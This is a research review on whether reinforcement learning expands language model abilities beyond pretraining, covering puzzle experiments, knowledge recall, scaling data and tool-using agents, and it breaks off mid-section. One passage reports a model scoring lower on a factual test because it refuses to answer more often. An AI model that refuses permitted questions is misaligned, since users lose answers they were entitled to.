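Ordinary benchmarks are poor tests for new abilities, because a decent base model can already solve most of the problems in a few hundred attempts. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) built tasks on which the starting model failed completely. They based one set on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The team invented a text format for the factories and wrote new puzzles, so neither could have been in the pretraining data.

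Qwen3-4B solved none of the 100 test puzzles in one family, with 128 attempts at each. Those 12,800 failures put its average success rate below about 1 in 4,000. RL with a pass-or-fail reward produced no improvement, as the zero-gradient argument predicts. The researchers then gave partial credit for the share of test cases that each factory handled correctly. After about 100 steps, the rate of complete solutions had risen slightly but was still below 1%. When they switched back to the pass-or-fail reward, the model now had occasional successes to learn from. Little seemed to change for about 450 more steps, but then the success rate rose abruptly, and the final model solved all 100 test puzzles.

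Stopping the run after 400 of those steps would have suggested that RL couldn't teach the task. Partial credit wasn't enough on a harder family of puzzles, where complete solutions stayed at zero throughout. Practice on easier puzzles could replace partial credit, but only if they were the right kind. Training on puzzles about matching colour patterns led to near-complete mastery of the target family, which also involved finding patterns, while equally difficult puzzles about treating colours as binary numbers didn't help.

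Sun and colleagues did not control what Qwen3-4B had learned in pretraining, so the data might have included something close to the solution. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) removed that uncertainty by pretraining a small model from scratch on an artificial language. The language has 20 letters, and its rules allow each letter to expand into certain strings. For instance, *a* can become *qs*, and *q* can become *nd*. In pretraining, the model saw long chains in which each step expanded one letter or contracted one string back into a letter.

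For RL, the team gave the model a long string and rewarded it for reducing the string to the correct single letter. For example, *ndiq* becomes *qiq*, then *qs*, then *a*, which takes three steps. The model could write at most 256 tokens, which was too few to solve the harder problems one step at a time. It could solve those only by taking shortcuts, which pretraining had not included.

The pretrained model solved 17.5% of 80 such problems within 1,024 attempts each, and none of the 32 in the two hardest groups. After RL, the model could solve problems in those groups within 16 attempts. Since the team knew every rule, they could check each step the model wrote. RL first made the model better at single steps. After about 5,000 rounds, the model began to merge several steps into one valid step, and by about 12,500 these merged steps outnumbered single ones. It also learned to make two independent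 contractions at once, and then reused these shortcuts on new problems.

The team compared this with a simpler method, in which they fine-tuned the model on its own successful attempts and threw the failures away. This worked faster at first but then levelled off, because the model picked up many invalid shortcuts. The mathematics of GRPO explains the difference. Suppose that $n$ of $G$ attempts succeed, and that a certain shortcut appears in $k^+$ of the successes and $k^-$ of the failures. The pressure on the shortcut is proportional to

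$$\sqrt{n(G-n)}\left(\frac{k^+}{n}-\frac{k^-}{G-n}\right)$$

If an invalid shortcut appears in half the successes and half the failures, GRPO doesn't reinforce it, because the positive and negative updates cancel out. Fine-tuning on the successes does reinforce it, because the model is trained to imitate everything in them.

The shortcuts still depended on pretraining. The team pretrained two models on data with the same overall share of contractions, but the contractions tended to follow one another in the first model's data and were more scattered in the second's. RL produced far more shortcuts in the first model. The rules appeared equally often in both datasets, but only the first had many examples of a reduction carried out over several steps.

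This is strong evidence that RL can construct a procedure that was not in the pretraining data, but weaker evidence that RL lets a model solve new problems, because the difficulty comes from the length limit. With a higher limit, the pretrained model might have solved some of the hard problems one step at a time.

Abdulsalam and colleagues found the same effect in Qwen3-4B, an ordinary pretrained model. They fine-tuned it to simplify logic circuits one gate at a time, using made-up gate names so that it couldn't rely on earlier knowledge. The fine-tuned model solved 39 of 40 circuits whose step-by-step solutions fitted within the length limit, but rarely solved longer ones even in 1,024 attempts. After RL, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 circuits in four increasingly difficult groups of 40, with up to 16 attempts per circuit. Every step in those solutions was logically valid.

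The new skill extended a little beyond the training problems. RL had required two kinds of shortcut, both of which remove an expression with a constant value. The model correctly applied a third shortcut of this type on 7 of 9 circuits. It never used a different sort of simplification, reducing "(X and Y) or X" to X, which would have helped on 11 circuits.

### Combining known skills

The shortcuts are one example of a general possibility, that pretraining supplies the parts and the model learns to combine them through RL. Lifan Yuan and colleagues tested this directly in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025). As Qu describes the experiment, they taught a model individual functions without showing it one function applied to the result of another. The model then learned these combinations through RL, and the ability carried over to new settings. Abdulsalam and colleagues object that the model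 had already seen many examples of combining operations in ordinary pretraining. RL may have strengthened a general habit the model already had.

Yuan and colleagues ran RL on combinations of skills. Other teams got different results, partly because they tested whether RL on separate skills is enough for a model to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), a benchmark of mathematics problems, accuracy on the separate skills often exceeded 69% after RL on those skills alone, but models that had mastered two skills nearly always failed when a problem required both. Sun and colleagues had more success with programs that simulate bouncing balls. After RL on six separate features, such as gravity or a moving container, Qwen3-4B wrote correct programs for several unseen combinations 60–70% of the time, up from almost never. Sun and colleagues suggest that programs are easier to combine because a programmer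 can often join two modules without a new plan. The same model still failed on problems that needed a new kind of insight, such as spotting a starting position that makes the ball's motion repeat. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but training on separate skills may not be enough for the combinations.

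RL sometimes fails even when it trains on the combinations themselves. Krishnamurthy and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on arithmetic modulo 11, with the numbers renamed to make the task unfamiliar. Some problems gave a starting number and asked for the result of several operations, while others gave the result and asked for the starting number. They fine-tuned the model to work forwards through the operations, backwards, or either way at random, then ran RL on longer problems. They controlled the fine-tuning data but not the pretraining.

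| Method taught before RL | Find the result, before → after RL | Find the start, before → after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards only | 97% → 99% | 11% → 11% |
| Backwards only | 12% → 12% | 39% → 96% |
| Either, at random | 64% → 97% | 27% → 94% |

RL taught the third model to choose the right method for each problem, which took only about 40 steps, and it made the backward method far more reliable on long problems. It didn't lead either of the other models to discover the method it lacked. Qwen2.5 had presumably met the idea of undoing a calculation during pretraining, so a method's presence somewhere in the pretraining data was not enough for RL to bring it out. (The team kept a KL penalty throughout, which would have made a neglected method harder to recover.)

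They then chained problems together, so that the answer to one fed into the next. When the fine-tuning data had included chains of two, RL extended the skill to chains of three to five. When the data had included only single problems, RL made no progress, even though the model could solve each problem on its own. They acknowledge that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

Qu's experiments with digit strings offer a way to reconcile them. Qu tried to predict RL's gains from two measurements of the starting model: how well it performs each component skill, and how often it produces a complete solution. Component skills predicted the gains poorly. Of the three models that had mastered both operations, only Gemma, which occasionally produced complete solutions before RL, improved. Models with weaker component skills sometimes did better. Qu trained some of these on only one operation,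 then on 300 examples of mixed problems. They still couldn't perform the second operation when asked for it alone, but they solved 2–9% of the test problems within 64 attempts. RL raised that to 24–55%. Here RL greatly expanded coverage from the low level that the supervised examples had provided.

A large, well-trained model may occasionally produce a correct combination without any such examples, while a model with 1.5 billion weights produces none. If so, Yuan's team and Krishnamurthy's may have observed the same mechanism on either side of the threshold at which a model starts to produce correct combinations. Nobody has tested this by running both tasks on the same models.

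### What changes inside the model

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for new skills in the network's internal activity. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity into features, many of which people can interpret. They trained a single autoencoder on activity from 13 stages of one RL run on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct so that they could compare features across stages.

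RL mostly strengthened features connected with layout, such as paragraph breaks and the start of a new step. This mattered because the reward required the answer to appear inside a special tag or box. Most of the apparent improvement in mathematics came from better presentation. The share of answers that were both correct and properly marked rose from 5.0% to 17.5%, but the share that were correct in any format rose only from 27.5% to 30.8%. Artificially boosting the same features in the original model, without RL, raised these shares to 19.2% and 33.3%.

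They then resumed training for 2,000 steps, and accuracy, counting correct answers in any format, rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. They regard this as a modest but real improvement in reasoning. The percentages are consistent with a test of 120 problems. The gain would then be 13 more correct answers, and chance could account for part of it. The gain could also be sharpening, because higher accuracy on one attempt doesn't show that the original model would have failed to solve the same problems in many attempts.

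The team did make that check for a different model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. They found 29 GSM8K problems that the base model got wrong when it always chose the most likely token, but got right after RL. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. However, it already succeeded on 23.5% of single attempts at them, so these problems were within its reach before RL. The result shows that RL sharpens a model on easy problems, but it provides little evidence about hard ones.

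The team's comparison of RL with prompting is more informative. Putting a few worked examples in the prompt raised a base model's accuracy on GSM8K from 39.6% to 74.8%, almost matching the 76.0% it reached through RL. On MATH-500, a set of harder competition problems, examples raised accuracy only from 36.0% to 45.2%, while RL raised it to 61.4%. Prompting therefore produced nearly all of RL's gain on GSM8K but only about a third of it on MATH-500.

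### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from how hard the problems were for the starting model. In the experiments by Yue and colleagues, the base model solved 69% of the problems in one test set and 96% in another within 256 attempts. That left little for RL to add, and a few hard problems barely affect an average. The clearest gains came on tasks chosen because the starting model never, or almost never, solved them. Even on these tasks, RL needed help reaching a first success, such as partial credit, related easier tasks or a few examples.

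Training length matters too, but its effect depends on the tasks. Sun's team and Abdulsalam's both saw new abilities appear only after a long delay. But when Yue and colleagues trained for more steps on the same 2,000 problems, coverage steadily fell. Wu and colleagues saw coverage on two benchmarks rise partway through training and then fall below its starting level. Longer training seems to help when it keeps giving the model problems it is only just beginning to solve. In Krishnamurthy's experiments, RL on problems no longer than those in the fine-tuning data left the forward-only and backward-only models slightly worse at long problems, while RL on longer ones greatly improved the backward method.

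RL's results also depend on how the starting model was trained. In the artificial language, scattered practice at the basic steps was not enough. Qu notes that Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), who also controlled pretraining, found that RL's gains depended on whether a task lay near the edge of the model's competence. Qu also cites Bansal and colleagues (2026), who applied RL directly to models partway through pretraining and improved both pass@1 and pass@k at larger k. When they fine-tuned the models first, RL mainly sharpened them. Many studies of the ceiling start from fine-tuned models, so they may underestimate what RL can add to a base model.

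The researchers disagree about what counts as new. Krishnamurthy and colleagues describe going from chains of two problems to chains of five as improving an old strategy, while Abdulsalam and colleagues describe merging three known steps into one as a new strategy. Either description is reasonable, since almost any new proof or program consists of familiar steps. But the hard ceiling is a claim about complete solutions, so the factory puzzles and logic circuits are evidence against it, though not against the view that pretraining has to supply the parts.

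These experiments also leave the soft ceiling largely untested. Testing it would require measuring how much RL each of a series of increasingly strong base models needs to reach the same score. Most of the experiments instead fix the amount of RL and test whether the model improved.

### From small models to frontier ones

Small experiments can refute universal claims. If RL can take a 4-billion-weight model from no successes in 12,800 attempts to solving every test puzzle, then RL can sometimes go beyond what its starting model could practically produce. Small models also let researchers control the training data and check every step, which nobody outside the leading companies can do with a frontier model.

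These experiments can't show how often such gains occur in frontier training, or how large they are. The largest model had 32 billion weights, and most had between 1 and 7 billion. The RL runs were also tiny. The 450-step run by Yue and colleagues produced about 460,000 rollouts, less than half of what Microsoft AI's production run generated in a day. A production run of that size can cover a huge range of tasks at many levels of difficulty, which gives a model more chances to progress from one skill to the next.

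Scale could change the answer in either direction. A frontier base model has more component skills and will more often find a correct combination by chance, so it may get past the obstacle that stopped Qu's smaller models. But for the same reason it has more unused coverage, so more of its progress could come from sharpening alone. Frontier tasks also lack some conveniences of laboratory tasks. Sun and colleagues could generate hundreds of puzzles from a template and give partial credit for each test case a factory passed. An unsolved research problem may have no easier versions that lead up to it and no way to score partial progress.

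## Does pretraining limit what a model knows, or also what it can do?

RL's clearest gains in these experiments came on tasks that need almost no knowledge of the world, such as designing a sorting factory or shortening a string of letters. Most expert work requires both factual knowledge and procedural skill. Programming, for example, requires knowing the names of a library's functions, but also checking changes and abandoning an approach that isn't working. If pretraining limits only knowledge, a developer with a weak base model could still build a strong reasoner, though one with limited factual knowledge.

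A model can't work out the year a museum opened, just as it can't work out the bishop's birthplace, so it must have stored the answer. A rare theorem is an intermediate case, because a model that has never seen it might still prove it from scratch with extra computation.

### Why rewards teach facts slowly

A sentence in the training text simply states a museum's opening year, while in RL the model has to guess it. If 500 years are equally plausible, the first correct guess takes about 500 attempts on average. Such a year contains about 9 bits of information, and every extra bit doubles the number of guesses. One name out of a million equally plausible ones contains about 20 bits and takes about a million guesses, yet the sentence that states it is hardly any longer. (Pretraining usually has to repeat a fact many times before the model retains it, but the number of repetitions doesn't double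 with each bit.)

Training with rewards works better for skills than for facts. For example, the habit of checking each step helps with thousands of different problems, and a reward on any of them can strengthen it.

### How many facts fit in a model?

In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on artificial facts whose information content they knew, and found that a model can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per weight. A model with 7 billion weights could therefore hold 14 billion bits, which they estimated to be more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain together. Bojie Li reports in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) that Morris and colleagues later put the capacity at about 3.6 bits per weight. How much of this capacity a model uses depends on its training. Bojie Li cites an estimate that memorising all of Wikidata, a large public database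 of facts, would take about a trillion weights and 100 passes through the data.

Li then tested whether real models follow the same pattern, using 1,400 questions about facts that a model can't derive, such as founding years and the work of little-known computer scientists. Across 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion weights, every tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size. The estimated improvement was 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

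At a fixed model size, scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose by about 2 points a month. Scores on SimpleQA, which asks short questions about obscure facts and requires less reasoning, rose by only 0.03 points a month. Developers have evidently found ways to fit much more reasoning ability into a model of a given size, but not many more facts. Li's data don't show how much of the reasoning gain came from RL, since developers also improved their pretraining data and distilled from stronger models.

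Part of the link between size and score in Li's test comes from how Li chose the questions. Li sorted them by difficulty using six models of increasing size, and dropped those that a smaller model answered correctly and a larger one didn't. But scores on SimpleQA, whose questions weren't filtered this way, follow size almost as closely, although Li could compare only ten models on it.

Among the newest models in Li's results, GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% and Claude Fable 5 scored 80.5%. OpenAI's "Pro" versions, which have stronger post-training and reason for longer, mostly scored only about one point higher than the ordinary versions. The scores understate the knowledge of models that often refuse to answer, because a refusal counts the same as a wrong answer. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 61.9%, below several of its predecessors, and Li attributes this mainly to more frequent refusals.

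### DeepSeek's knowledge gap

DeepSeek has documented the difference between knowledge and reasoning in its own models. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) acknowledged that V3 trailed GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet on SimpleQA, and explained that DeepSeek had devoted more of the training data to Chinese knowledge. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) instead reported that V3.2 had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because its training had used fewer FLOP.

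The gap in reasoning was much smaller. V3.2 scored 93.1% on the 2025 AIME, against 94.6% for GPT-5. DeepSeek also trained a variant called Speciale, using only reasoning data and a weaker penalty on long answers. The table compares Speciale with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest closed model in DeepSeek's comparison.

| Test | V3.2 | V3.2-Speciale | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT, February 2025 (competition mathematics) | 92.5% | 99.2% | 97.5% |
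| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 82.4% | 85.7% | 91.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (specialist questions from many fields) | 25.1% | 30.6% | 37.7% |

Speciale overtook Gemini in competition mathematics, where a fairly small body of standard theory is enough for many problems. It remained well behind on the two tests that draw on specialist knowledge. We would expect this pattern if pretraining limited what a model knows, though the two companies' models also differ in many other ways.

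DeepSeek's next generation offers a cleaner comparison, because the company tested three of its own base models under identical conditions. All three use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some of the weights are active for each token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives these scores from before any post-training:

| Base model | Total weights | Active weights | SimpleQA-Verified (facts) | FACTS Parametric (facts) | BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | MATH |
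|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3.2 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 28.3 | 27.1 | 87.6 | 60.5 |
| V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 30.1 | 33.9 | 86.9 | 57.4 |
| V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 55.2 | 62.6 | 87.5 | 64.5 |

V4-Pro has 5.6 times as many weights as V4-Flash, and its pretraining took about 3.9 times as much compute. Its scores on the two factual tests are nearly twice as high, while its reasoning scores are only slightly higher. BIG-Bench Hard may exaggerate the contrast, since scores near 87% leave little room for improvement. Pretraining a larger model with more compute filled much of the knowledge gap that DeepSeek had described.

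V4-Flash complicates DeepSeek's explanation. It scores higher than V3.2 on both factual tests with less than half the weights and probably less pretraining compute. The six-FLOP rule gives about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for V4-Flash and at least 3.3 × 10²⁴ for V3.2, because V3.2 descends from V3, which DeepSeek trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. DeepSeek trained V4-Flash on 32 trillion tokens from an improved and expanded corpus. Pretraining compute alone therefore doesn't determine how much a model knows, since a developer can also add knowledge by training a smaller model on more and better text.

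After post-training, the smaller V4-Flash matched V4-Pro's reasoning performance when DeepSeek let it think for longer, but it remained behind on knowledge. Longer thinking can make up for a smaller model's weaker reasoning more easily than for its missing facts.

### Has the model lost the fact, or failed to recall it?

A model may answer a question wrongly even though it has stored the fact. For example, it may be able to say where the band Oasis played its first gig, yet fail to say which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) separated missing facts from facts that are hard to recall. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the Wikipedia passage leading up to the fact and had it supply the missing name or date without reasoning first. To test recall, they asked about the same fact in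 four ways, without the passage, and required the model to answer all four correctly most of the time.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the 2,150 facts but failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them when they answered directly. With reasoning switched on, they still missed 11–12%. In Google's smaller Gemma 3 family, many more facts were missing, though the share that a model hadn't stored fell from 85% at 1 billion weights to 23% at 27 billion.

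These results may be compatible with Li's finding that even the best models are missing many facts. Calderon and colleagues used fairly prominent facts from Wikipedia and tested storage with the surrounding passage as a cue. Li's hardest questions come without a passage and cover obscure places, institutions and computer scientists. The leading models answered only about 22–28% of them. Frontier models seem to have stored nearly all of the better-known facts, and some of their failures on Li's questions may be failures of recall.

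Reasoning helps models recall facts they have stored. Among the facts that models with built-in reasoning couldn't recall directly, reasoning recovered 40–65% of those they had stored and 5–20% of the rest. The difference would probably be smaller if reasoning mainly helped models deduce or guess answers.

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) compared the same models with reasoning switched on and off. Switching it on doesn't change the weights, so any improvement can't come from learning new facts. With reasoning on, the models were more likely to answer simple factual questions correctly at least once in k attempts (pass@k), for every k up to 100. The gain was often larger at higher k, so reasoning gave the models access to answers they practically couldn't produce without it.

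Gekhman and colleagues found two causes. The first was extra computation. When they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified still rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. The second was that recalling related facts makes the answer easier to find. The model named the wrong person as the tenth king of Nepal when it answered directly, but the right one after listing the earlier kings. The researchers extracted such facts from the reasoning, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and gave the rest to the model with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the benefit.

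### Can RL improve recall?

In *Beyond Reasoning*, Wanli Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained models by RL to answer factual questions without any written reasoning. They removed every test question about the same fact as a training question, so that models couldn't score well by memorising answers during training. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) instead let the model reason before it answered. They trained it only on trivia questions from TriviaQA and also tested it on several other question sets.

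| Accuracy before → after RL | Llama-3.1-8B (Yang and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-7B (Yang and colleagues) | GPT-OSS-20B (Ma and Hewitt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63.5% → 69.9% | 49.4% → 59.9% | 60.1% → 70.0% |
| Natural Questions (real Google searches) | 30.2% → 46.4% | 21.4% → 34.1% | 30.7% → 34.9% |
| SimpleQA | 5.4% → 4.7% | 4.2% → 3.9% | 3.5% → 4.1% |

RL clearly improved recall on the first two collections, but not on SimpleQA, where the models almost never produced the correct answer before RL. V4-Pro's base model, however, scored 25 points higher than V4-Flash's on the cleaned-up version of SimpleQA.

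Most of the recall gains look like sharpening, where RL raises the probability of answers the model could already give. On Natural Questions, one or two attempts after RL were about as good as 16 or 32 before it, and the gap between the original and RL-trained models narrowed considerably by 256 attempts. When Yang and colleagues took the most common of 32 answers from the original models, accuracy barely improved, so RL must have made some correct answers more likely even though they had been less common than some wrong ones.

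They also found that the hardest training questions were the most useful. Training only on questions that a model had failed 128 times in a row produced 83% of the full improvement. A model can still learn from such questions, because a correct answer too rare to appear in 128 attempts may turn up during RL. Since the test covered different facts, the model must have learned something general about retrieving what it had stored.

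Part of the improvement in such experiments can come from learning to give answers in the expected form. Ma and Hewitt's model gained 27 points on TriviaQA when they required its answer to match the reference exactly, but only 10 points when they accepted an answer that contained the reference, so much of the larger gain came from the form of the answers.

These results support Raschka's view that post-training gives a model access to knowledge from pretraining. They also show that recall is partly a skill, which RL can improve across many facts at once, even though RL is a poor way to add facts.

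### Skills that a few examples can supply

Pretraining affects skills too, but a missing skill may be far easier to fix than a gap in knowledge. The best-known evidence is from *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025), in which Gandhi and colleagues applied the same RL to two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target. Qwen improved much more than Llama. Even before RL, Qwen often checked its work and backtracked when an approach failed, while Llama rarely did either.

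The team then fine-tuned Llama on a small number of examples that displayed these habits. After that, RL improved Llama about as much as Qwen, or more. Examples with wrong final answers worked about as well as those with correct ones, provided they displayed the same habits, so Llama benefited from the procedure in the examples rather than from correct solutions. Because the team added the habits to Llama, the experiment also shows that they helped cause the improvement, which a comparison of Qwen with Llama could not have shown.

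This weakens the argument that a developer with a poor base model can't catch up. Llama's original response to RL looked like a ceiling, but a little fine-tuning removed it. Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that RL alone didn't teach a model a method of calculation it lacked, but greatly improved the method once fine-tuning had taught it. In both cases someone had to know which skill was missing and be able to demonstrate it. That is easy for Countdown, where backtracking and verification mattered most and anyone can check a sum, but much harder for research, where even experts may struggle to describe what they do well.

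### Where knowledge and skill overlap

The distinction between knowledge and skill is useful, but it is hard to maintain in difficult work, where a model has to recall the right facts at the right moment and reason from them. An early factual error can lead to a wrong conclusion. Gekhman and colleagues checked the facts in Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning on SimpleQA-Verified and found that the final answer was correct 41% of the time when all the facts were true and 26% of the time when any were false. Harder questions explain some of this difference, since they produce more errors in both the facts and the final answers, but a smaller gap remained when they compared attempts at the same question.

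V4-Flash kept up with V4-Pro on reasoning tests and several agent tests, but fell behind on the most difficult agent tasks. Missing knowledge could explain this, because a model is more likely to need a fact it doesn't know during a long task. But V4-Pro may also have learned better procedures in pretraining. DeepSeek's comparison can't separate the two explanations, since V4-Pro has both more weights and more knowledge.

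Pretraining also does not strictly limit what a model knows, because a model can learn facts at any stage by training on text that states them. A developer can train a finished model on new documents, although Zitong Yang found that learning from a small collection this way takes a lot of data for the knowledge gained. Yang's solution is to have a language model rewrite the documents in many different forms, so that the finished model is trained on the same facts repeatedly in new contexts.

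Search tools can supply facts without any further training. With search, V3.2's gap with Gemini 3 Pro on Humanity's Last Exam shrank from 12.6 points to 5.0. But search works best when a model already knows what to look for. Someone stuck on a proof may need a theorem from another field, but won't search for it without some idea that it exists. Exam questions are a weak test of whether a model knows what to look for, because their wording usually indicates where to start.

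## Do tool use and long tasks get past the ceiling?

Most tests of the ceiling give a model a problem and grade what it writes. But developers increasingly train models as agents, which work through a task by searching the web, running code and editing files. This could take RL past the base model in two ways. First, tools can bring in facts and computation that the model lacks, and their output can reveal a mistake in time to fix it. Second, a small improvement in each step of a long task can decide whether the whole task succeeds.

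### How agents learn

In RL on single answers, the model writes the entire rollout. In agentic RL, it writes an action, such as a search query or a command. The environment carries out the action and returns a result, which the model reads before choosing its next action. This continues until the model stops or reaches a limit, and a checker then scores the outcome. The probability of a particular rollout $\tau$ with $T$ steps is

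$$P(\tau) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\; E(o_t \mid h_t, a_t)$$

where $a_t$ is the action at step $t$, $o_t$ is the environment's reply, and $h_t$ is everything in the model's context at that point. RL can change only $\pi$, the model. The replies come from $E$, the environment, and developers usually leave them out of the weight update because the model didn't write them.

Kimi-Researcher, an agent from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is an early example of tool use on long tasks. According to *Kimi-Researcher* (2025), it averages 23 reasoning steps per task and looks at more than 200 web addresses. An agent like this can fill its context within 10 rounds, so Moonshot added software that discards documents the agent no longer needs, which lets a rollout run for more than 50 rounds. The reward depends on the final answer, but early steps earn more in a short successful rollout than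 in a long one.

### Why small errors matter in long tasks

If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, and any mistake ruins the task, it completes $t$ steps with probability $p^t$. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find the longest task that a model completes with probability $s$:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

| Reliability per step | Completes 50 steps | Completes 200 steps | Length completed half the time |
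|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | Less than one in a billion | About 7 steps |
| 95% | 8% | 0.004% | About 14 steps |
| 99% | 61% | 13% | About 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 95% | 82% | About 693 steps |

Tasks of 200 steps are realistic. Moonshot's launch post for Kimi K2 Thinking says the model can make 200–300 tool calls in a row.

Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 95% to 99% cuts its error rate to a fifth. At high reliability, halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task a model can complete. METR measures task length by how long people take. In its original results, the length that frontier models could handle doubled every seven months, as Sinha and colleagues note. If the number of steps grows in proportion to human time, models could achieve this by halving their error rate every seven months.

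The formula assumes that errors are independent, equally likely at every step, and impossible to correct. Sinha and colleagues tested real models on a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, so pretraining scale seems to help with reliability as well as knowledge.

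The models also got worse as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the more new ones the models made, and larger models were no less susceptible. Reasoning models didn't show this effect. When the researchers asked for many steps in a single turn, DeepSeek-V3 failed within four steps, while R1, which DeepSeek trained from the same base model, managed more than 100. RL doesn't account for the whole gap, because V3 had to answer without writing out its working.

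A model that gets feedback from its environment can correct some of its mistakes, so we no longer have to assume that they are all permanent. Suppose a model makes a mistake in 5% of its steps but uses error messages and failed tests to fix four out of five. Only 1% of steps then leave an uncorrected mistake, and the chance of completing a 200-step task rises from almost nothing to 13%. RL can teach a model to check for errors and respond to them, a habit that applies to many tasks.

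### Is a longer task a new ability?

At 95% reliability per step, a model completes a 200-step task about once in 28,500 attempts. A group of 64 rollouts would contain a success only 0.2% of the time, so RL on that task would learn almost nothing. But the same model completes 36% of 20-step tasks, which is ideal for RL. If training on those raises its reliability to 99% per step, and the improvement carries over to longer tasks, it will complete 13% of the 200-step tasks, and its pass@64 on them will rise from 0.2% to nearly 100%.

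That would refute the workable form of the hard ceiling, even though RL has only made the model more reliable at steps it already got right 19 times out of 20. A defender of the ceiling could still claim that RL adds no new kinds of step. This may be true, but it doesn't limit the length of the tasks a model can complete, so it gives little support to the expectation that RL's gains will run out.

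The distinction between new and latent abilities still matters when a task contains a step the model can't do at all. A model that always gets 199 steps of a 200-step task right and always fails the remaining one has an average reliability of 99.5%, but it never completes the task. More practice at the 199 steps won't help. A longer task is also more likely to require a fact or idea that the model didn't learn in pretraining.

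The effect on a weak base model depends on the same distinction. A model that is 90% reliable at each step still completes 12% of 20-step tasks, so RL has some successes to reinforce. To reach 99%, it has to cut its error rate tenfold, compared with fivefold for the model that starts at 95%. If unreliability is the main problem, the soft ceiling may not be much harder for a weaker model to get past.

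In practice, unreliability seems to explain many failures. *LEAD* (2026) attributes failures on long puzzles and algorithms largely to mistakes in carrying out a plan rather than an inability to make one. However, these puzzles come with simple rules, so they provide little evidence about tasks that require an unfamiliar idea.

### What tools add

Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, prove that tools can extend what a model can practically produce. Their example is a function that turns any input into an unpredictable string of $m$ bits, much like a cryptographic hash function. A model that can run the function gets the answer in one call, while a model that can't has to guess. Each guess succeeds with probability $2^{-m}$, so at 256 bits no realistic number of attempts would be enough.

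Tools also save space in the context window. A few dozen tokens of Python can check ten million numbers, but a model that checked them one by one in writing would run out of context long before it finished. A model working only in text can't carry out any method that requires this much computation, even if it has learned the method perfectly.

The proof compares the same language model with and without a tool, so it doesn't show whether RL helps. A base model without RL training also gets the benefit once someone connects it to Python. A fair test of whether RL gets a model past the ceiling therefore has to give the base model the same tools as the RL-trained model.

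Lin and Xu trained Qwen3-8B by RL on 10,000 mathematics problems, allowing it to run Python, and compared it with the original Qwen3-8B working only in text. Each model made 256 attempts at each of 512 difficult competition problems. The trained model solved 15.4% of the problems where the original failed every time, and the original solved only 1.8% where the trained model failed every time, with both figures counted as shares of all 512 problems. The trained model stayed ahead at every number of attempts, whereas the original models in Yue and colleagues' experiments overtook the trained ones as attempts increased. This is a large gain, but because only the trained model could use Python, the comparison can't show how much of the gain would have come from Python alone.

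The tool was useful for more than arithmetic. Even on the problems least suited to computation, the trained model's pass@256 was about 9 points higher. The model sometimes used code to test a conjecture before trying to prove it. In another experiment, Lin and Xu rewarded the model for using code sooner. It made its first call after about 1,000 tokens instead of 4,000 and made more than twice as many calls, but its accuracy on the 2025 AIME stayed the same.

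Kimi-Researcher's results are hard to interpret for a similar reason. Moonshot reports that its score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 8.6% to 26.9% "almost entirely" through agentic RL. It doesn't say whether the model had search tools when it scored 8.6%. If it didn't, web access alone could explain part of the improvement, since many of the exam's questions depend on specialist facts. After RL, the agent solved 40.2% of the questions within four attempts. Moonshot doesn't report the same figure for the starting model, so we can't tell how many of these questions it could already solve given several attempts.

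### Search agents given many attempts

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, gave the starting model and the trained models the same search tool. They measured pass@(k,T), the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds when each attempt allows at most $T$ rounds of interaction. The limit $T$ matters for questions such as the nationality of a certain film's director. An agent has to find the director's name before it can search for the nationality, so making more attempts with only one search each doesn't replace the second search.

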